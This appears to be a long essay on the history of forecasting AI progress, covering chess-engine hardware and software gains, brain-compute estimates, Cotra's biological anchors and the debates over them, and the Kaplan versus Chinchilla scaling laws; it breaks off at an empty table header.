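Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had already tried to separate the effects of hardware and software. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Grace estimates that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of this. That is close to the share that Ho and colleagues later found for training compute in language models. Grace calls the chess estimates "very noisy". For example, in 2008 the Swedish rating list moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After subtracting what other comparisons suggested for the cores and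 the operating system, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubling of processor speed, compared with 60 in chess programmers' folklore. The evidence for software is more direct. On equal hardware, the 2006 version of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points below a later version.

Thompson and colleagues seem to contradict this. Across programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. But software improved over the same decades as hardware, so fitting a line to strength and computing power alone can count gains from better programs as gains from hardware. Grace's comparisons are rough, but they avoid this problem by using equal hardware, so they are better evidence of how much hardware and software each contributed.

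*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how well a modern chess program would have played on old computers. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search, ran about 10,000 matches pitting it against slower versions of itself and older programs, and used published benchmarks to work out which computers could have reached each speed. Stockfish 8's rating dropped to Kasparov's 2,850 at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor in 1994. With modern software, a home computer could therefore have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that better software was worth 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

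This was a simulation, and it gave the slow machines as much memory as the fast ones, which overstates their performance. The gain from software was also smaller on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. Leela Chess Zero, an open program built like AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, although such programs can beat conventional ones on modern machines.

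It may be impossible to split progress in computer chess cleanly into hardware and software. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) raises the possibility that newer programs are better partly because programmers designed them for faster machines. Programmers also used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in chess programs, such as opening books and endgame tables.

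Later versions of Stockfish show that positions searched per second is a poor guide to playing strength, even between versions of one program on the same computer. In tests for *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 11 both searched about 7.5 million positions per second, yet Hippke rates version 11 about 150 points higher. Version 12 added a small neural network to the evaluation and slowed to 4.6 million, but it judged a position from one of the AlphaZero games as level, where the faster versions had wrongly preferred Black.

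### Why the forecast worked, and only for chess

When researchers tested a single program at different search speeds, as with Belle, Fritz 6 and Stockfish 8, its strength rose smoothly with the number of positions searched. The forecasts of a machine champion compared different programs, which is riskier. They turned out well because the leading programs of the 1980s and 1990s were alike. Hsu calls them all clones, in one way or another, of the 1970s program Chess 4.5. Deep Blue was similar enough to a faster Belle that Belle's results applied to it. Nobody could have used those results to predict AlphaZero, because its design changed how strength related to the number of positions searched.

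The number of positions searched per second in chess doesn't predict how well computers will play other games either. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, but it also used neural networks to choose which moves to examine.

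Progress in chess is also easy to forecast, because every game ends in a result that both sides accept and ratings go back decades. Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, since programmers can work to raise the score. Deep Blue's rating did not show what else a computer of its speed could do. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to answer that question by comparing computers with the human brain.

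## Brain-equivalent computing power as a date for human-level AI

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see with two cameras, but his mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it lacked computing power and tried to work out how much. He reasoned that a computer matching the brain's operations per second could, with suitable programs, match the brain's abilities, and that he could use the falling price of computing to predict when this would happen.

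### Moravec's retina

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. He got about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers then used. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years.

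For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started instead from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function he understood best. It has about a million output fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, as Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*:

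1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons gave 10^13. In the late 1990s he switched to scaling by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate rose to 10^14.

Moravec had some evidence that hardware was holding AI back. For decades, robotics researchers had worked with computers that ran about a million instructions per second. Those speeds began to rise around 1990 and reached 100 million by the mid-1990s, and robots began to do things like drive long distances at speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he argued that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware.

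Moravec's dates for human-level AI varied more than his dates for hardware. According to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines running at 10^14 to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected that speed in a personal computer.

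### Kurzweil and the price of a brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil got a higher figure by counting connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Yudkowsky relates that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted a $1,000 computer would reach this speed in 2023. He also predicted that by 2049 a $1,000 computer would have ten billion times the computing power of a human brain, and that by 2059 that machine would cost one cent.

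Supercomputers reached Moravec's first retina-based figure, 10^13 operations per second, ahead of schedule. Several had exceeded it by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one that did so from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the speeds and prices of two machines as of 2020. The V100, a chip used for AI, ran at up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion.

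| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Predicted hardware | Hardware available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputer by about 2010, $10,000 computer by 2020–2030 | Supercomputers by the early 2000s, a $10,000 chip by 2020 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 computer by about 2030 | A $10,000 chip by 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer in 2023 | A $1 billion supercomputer 20 times as fast by 2020 |

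Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years after 2020, 10^14 FLOP/s would cost $1,000 in about 2028. Kurzweil was much too optimistic about price. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, one two-thousandth of his figure. But none of these machines was as capable as a person when it reached its threshold. The Virginia Tech machine had the speed that Moravec thought necessary in *Mind Children*, but in 2004 nobody knew how to write a program that would make it as capable as a person.

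### A range for the brain

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, rather than the minimum needed. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is an old steel one. Studying the old bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a clever builder could use.

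His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. On the estimates he finds most plausible, each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He argues that this range probably also covers learning and the brain's other forms of signalling.

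The retina was a less reliable basis for Moravec's estimate than he had hoped, because it also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that imitate its output more fully use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these models little weight, partly because they may use far more computation than the task requires.

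Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Moravec's two retina-based figures and Kurzweil's all fall within Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's speed would leave out the computation needed to create the software. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A forecast for systems of this kind has to start from the computation needed to train them.

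### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra attempted this in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), often called Bio Anchors. The report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It combines a probability distribution over the compute needed to train such a system using 2020 methods with a projection of how much compute a developer could afford each year.

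According to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, two of the report's anchors measure computation that has already happened. The lifetime anchor is all the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. That is about 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s, but Cotra set the median at 10^28, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor is all the computation done in nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

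Three more anchors, which carry most of the weight, estimate the cost of training a neural network as big as a brain. They multiply three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. The number of samples comes from scaling laws, under which a model with more parameters needs more training data.

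The middle quantity, the effective horizon length, is the hardest to estimate. It is how much experience the model needs before it is clear whether a change to its parameters made it better or worse. This is about a second for guessing the next word, but might be months for running a scientific project. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 3 × 10^14 samples of 30 seconds each would take about 10^32 FLOP to train. If the samples were a thousand times longer, training would take a thousand times as much computing power.

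But many long tasks might not need long samples. As Karnofsky points out, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. Cotra therefore divided the range of horizons into three. A final anchor, the genome, combines the brain's processing speed, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
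|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training on samples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training on samples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training on samples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
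| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median, and their weighted sum is the distribution over required compute. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution at or below the amount of compute a developer could afford by then. If each anchor were a single point and a developer could afford 10^35 FLOP, the probability would be 60%, the combined weight of the anchors at or below that amount.

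For the second half of the forecast, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

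Cotra's model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median date to 2050.

### Why the yearly rate matters more than the brain

The calculation is easier to follow with a single requirement in place of the distribution. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10^8 times as much compute as today's largest training run, and that cheaper hardware and higher spending together add half a power of ten each year. If recipes improve by a factor r each year, the wait is:

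years = gap in powers of ten / (0.5 + log10 r)

| Progress in recipes | Gap of 8 powers of ten | Gap of 9 | Gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed compute halves every 2.5 years | 12.9 years | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| Threefold gain a year | 8.2 years | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Sixfold gain a year | 6.3 years | 7.0 | 9.4 |

A tenfold error in the compute required moves the date by 1.6 years at the slowest growth rate and by less than a year at the fastest. An error in the brain figure moves it somewhat more, because a bigger model also needs more samples. If the brain's computing speed is ten times Carlsmith's central figure, the training requirement might rise nearly a hundredfold, adding about three years at the slowest rate. The choice of growth rate matters more, because an error in the rate compounds every year. Going from the slowest rate to the fastest shortens the wait by more than six and a half years.

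Cotra's forecast is sensitive in the same way. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumes rates that multiply to about 2.5× a year, or 0.39 powers of ten. At that pace, it takes 31 years to close a gap of 12 powers of ten, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of the distribution. Counting from 2020 gives 2051, almost exactly the median of the full model.

Algorithmic progress was the input Cotra had studied least. Cotra admits to "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The main source was a study by the OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers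 can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has yet trained.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach, from Moravec's version to Cotra's. He argues that the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. The brain is a single data point about how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

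Yudkowsky draws an analogy to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people can see that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

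He also argues that estimates of this kind are predictably too high. Researchers gain knowledge and rarely lose it, so the best known way to build a mind needs less computation over time. Anyone who said in 2006 that AI would need as much computation as evolution was assuming that nobody would find a better method than evolution, and researchers soon trained neural networks with far less computation.

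The essay's most concrete objection is to Cotra's rate of improvement for recipes. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every two to three years, it fell roughly fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. His objection suggests that the true rate was faster, or that no single rate can describe such a change.

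### Anchors as bounds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that most of this criticism missed the report's purpose. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), he quotes Cotra's argument that the forecast can be useful even if transformative AI comes from an entirely different method. By the time developers can afford a brute-force route, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. The anchors therefore give a soft upper bound on the date, but are much less informative about how early it could be.

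Cotra nevertheless treated the median as a central estimate, judging that the model's likely errors roughly balanced. The model probably overstated the chances in the first few years, because developers would also need suitable data, testing and perhaps regulatory approval, and understated them fifty years out, by which time researchers would probably have found another path.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument from bounds, replying that a bound holds only if the brute-force method would work at all. He suspected that enlarging the GPT design with 2021 training techniques would stop yielding worthwhile gains not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky expected something fairly close to that design to be a strong contender. Developers have since made great progress by scaling up and refining the same general approach, which favours Karnofsky's view on this point.

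In reply to the 20-watt comparison, Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if power had the same track record as computation. AI performance would have to improve steadily with the power used for computing, and AI would have to show insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption. There was some evidence of this pattern for computation. By Cotra's estimates, large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and an Open Philanthropy intern who compared the two concluded that AI could probably match the bee's most impressive abilities. This evidence is thin, but it makes computation a better basis for forecasts than power consumption.

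Under the reply, one commenter objected that the total computation of evolution is too large a bound to be relevant to dates. Karnofsky answered that, by the report's projections, even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. His answer depends on affordable compute continuing to grow for decades.

He also defended Moravec, arguing that a 1988 forecast of 2010–2020 should impress someone who expected transformative AI between 2025 and 2040, as he thought Yudkowsky did. At the time, most people would have said that such AI was nowhere near. This is a fair defence of Moravec's judgement, but it gives little support to the method, because a forecast can fall within the right few decades for the wrong reasons.

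### How the forecast has fared

Cotra was among the first to revise the dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35% and moved the median from about 2050 to 2040. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and Cotra now thought that training on short samples might be enough. Cotra also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, which accounts for part of the ten-year shift.

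In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, he found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and hardware prices but had left out the lengthening of training runs. They had also expected training methods to improve by 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%, a tripling each year.

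Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The expected rate is higher than Cotra's rate for after 2025, presumably because it covers the early years, when spending rises faster in the model. With the measured rates in place of the assumed ones, Davidson's model gives 2030. Simple division comes close to both dates. Starting in 2020, a gap of 12 powers of ten closes in 2042 at the expected rate and in 2032 at the actual one.

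According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's rate was too low because matching AlexNet had become easy and researchers had already found most of the possible savings. Progress is much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed early on how much of the forecast rested on thinly researched inputs, such as the recipe estimate, which relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that recipes would improve faster. He also warned that the model was overconfident because it treated rates like this as fixed numbers instead of ranges. It gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

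Astral Codex Ten also tests the anchors, but less convincingly. It rules out the anchor based on seconds because METR's time horizons have reached hours and are approaching a day. But METR measures how long people take on tasks that a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the samples needed to train the model. A model trained on short samples may still complete long tasks, as in Karnofsky's example of the essay, so METR's results can't show which anchor was right. The choice may not matter much, since the forecast hardly changes when the review keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

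Some of the model's successors no longer use the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model that predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. This model still forecasts growth in effective compute, but it estimates the amount required from METR's measurements of existing systems. This replaces a guess about biology with a guess about the length of the tasks AI must be able to do, which researchers can at least check against new models as they appear.

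Cotra, who now works at METR, has continued to find AI progressing faster than forecast. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts in every area. By March, Cotra considered the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored the year's other predictions five months early, after a run of AI proofs seemed to disprove one of them. That prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and on closer inspection Cotra found the result more ambiguous.

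## Parameter counts from GPT-3 to Chinchilla and after

Cotra's training anchors relied on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its parameters, data or training compute. AI companies used the same kind of law to decide how large to make their next models. From 2020 to 2022, people usually ranked language models by parameter count. Then a model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion that had used about as much training compute.

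### Why the early scaling laws favoured size

For their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss followed a simple law in its number of parameters, N:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5%. The loss fell in a similar way with more text and with more compute.

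Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that the best use of a compute budget was to train a very large model and end training long before it stopped improving. In their fit, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text.

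They also saw that their laws could not hold indefinitely. If the amount of text grows that slowly, the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for text allows. The two laws start to conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

### The race to a trillion parameters

The largest models of the next two years followed this advice closely. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of several of them and the amount of text they were trained on. The table adds two models that passed a trillion parameters.

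| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | 1,600 | – | – |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1,750 | – | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |

Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on no more text. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) calls it the largest "monolithic" language model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, its training took about 9,900 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the amount at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling laws to fail. Their estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in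 either direction, so the match may be a coincidence.

Switch Transformer and the 1.75-trillion-parameter version of Wu Dao each use only a small part of their parameters on each token. *Trillions of Parameters*, a news item from the time, calls Switch Transformer the first published work to exceed a trillion parameters. Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the development of Wu Dao, described the 1.75-trillion version as the world's largest language model. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* noted that the Wu Dao team had first built a training system like Google's. It also said the model was ten times larger than GPT-3, which is the comparison most readers would remember.

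### The rumour about GPT-4

In August 2021 the chip maker Cerebras announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Cerebras called parameters "synapse equivalents". By that measure, the largest AI clusters, which handled about a trillion parameters, had reached 1% of a brain. The new system could hold 120 trillion parameters. In the announcement, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory said that for language models "the more parameters, the better the results".

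In *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Will Knight of Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman was selling hardware for models of that size, but he admitted in the interview that none existed, and Cerebras had tested its system with made-up parameters.

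In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a blogger describes what happened after repeating the claim a month later in a post that reached 100,000 views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the figure at an online meeting soon afterwards but asked the audience not to pass on what he said. The blogger did not publish a correction until April 2022. The rumour spread much further after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Two posts with charts comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 together drew 5 million views.

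In January 2023 Altman called the rumoured figure of 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. After GPT-4 came out, the news site Semafor cited eight anonymous sources in reporting that it had one trillion parameters (summarised in Lifeboat's *GPT-4 has a trillion parameters*). If that is right, the rumoured figure was a hundred times too high.

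The comparison with the brain that made 100 trillion parameters sound like a natural endpoint is weak even as biology, since Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses runs up to ten times higher. It also covers only the size of the network and ignores the amount of training data, which turned out to be the more urgent problem for language models.

### Three ways to find the best size

Like Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how many parameters and tokens give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways.

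"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, trained models of many sizes for four different lengths of time each, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports an experiment that fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Within a budget, a larger model gets less text. As size increases, the loss first falls and then rises, because small models lack capacity and large ones have seen too little text. Fitting the lowest-loss models across the nine budgets showed the best parameter count growing as compute to the power 0.49, and the best token count as compute to the power 0.51.

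Finally, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having a limited amount of text. This fit gave powers of 0.46 and 0.54.

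All three methods imply that developers should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion. With a hundred times more compute, a developer should make the model about ten times larger and use about ten times more text, instead of making it 29 times larger and using 3.5 times more text. The first method gives roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and about twelve times the compute that GPT-3 received.

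The same ratio shows that the rumour about GPT-4 was far-fetched. A model with 100 trillion parameters, all used on every token, would need 2,000 trillion training tokens, about four times the central estimate for all the text on the indexed web. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly two million times as much as DeepMind's largest models had used.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many. The formula predicts these losses:

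Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, and the extra text lowers it by 0.09. The net reduction of 0.06 is small. It means that Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token about 6% more probability than Gopher does, though the difference in their test scores was much easier to see.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Chinchilla, 70B | Gopher, 280B | GPT-3, 175B | Megatron-Turing, 530B |
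|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 | – | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average was already above the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023, more than a year later. Megatron-Turing NLG, the model with the most parameters in the table, led only on PIQA, by 0.2 points.

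The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effects of model size and amount of training text. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried both set-ups on a 680-million-parameter model, the newer one performed clearly better, so these changes account for some of Chinchilla's lead. A larger body of training text is also more likely to contain some of the test material, so the researchers put less weight on tests of plain text prediction than on exams like MMLU.

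Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment. For a training budget of 10^21 FLOP, the method of Kaplan and colleagues gives a model size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's method gives about 2.8 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained both models with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much compute the discovery saved by comparing the two sets of scaling laws. At the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, a developer who switched to DeepMind's ratio could reach the same loss with 1.75 times less compute. At the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model of 2022, the saving was fourfold. Developers had been using too many parameters for the compute they had, so they could make these savings without new chips or a new kind of network.

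### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. A model stopped early on that schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for a short run, so short training looked less useful than it was.

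This explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the older result and then changed the set-up one step at a time. They started from the power of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before a correction lowered it to 0.73.

| Set-up | Power of compute for the best number of parameters |
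|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84–0.86 |
| Also count the work of the output layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50–0.52 |

The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving it out understates a large model's computation by about 10%, and that of the smallest models by about 90%. During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues had made this period 1.6 billion tokens long for every model. That was at least as long as the best training run for a small model, so small models needed extra text just to complete the warm-up. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule for the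 disagreement between their results and Kaplan's, but it made little difference. The final set-up reached Hoffmann's answer without lowering the learning rate at all.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the gap to which parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into numbers the model can use, because the laws looked tidier without them. These can make up most of a small model's parameters but only a small share of a large model's. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with a million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, while one with a billion has 1.05 billion. Between these two models, the count without embeddings grows a thousandfold, but the full count grows only 182-fold.

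Pearce and Song then simulated small models from the DeepMind formula, leaving out the embedding parameters, and got a power of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. In real training runs with five tiny models, changing only what they counted moved the result from 0.49 to 0.74. The two papers give different weights to the causes of the error, but in both, a large part of it came from an omission that was serious in the small experimental models and negligible in the large models developers later built.

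### Correcting the formula

The DeepMind study also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the data to check the fitted formula, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these runs badly.

One cause was that the paper rounded DeepMind's fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion training tokens. The other cause was that the fitting program stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed. The early stop also explained why the paper gave an uncertainty range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for one of the powers. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require around 600,000 training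 runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
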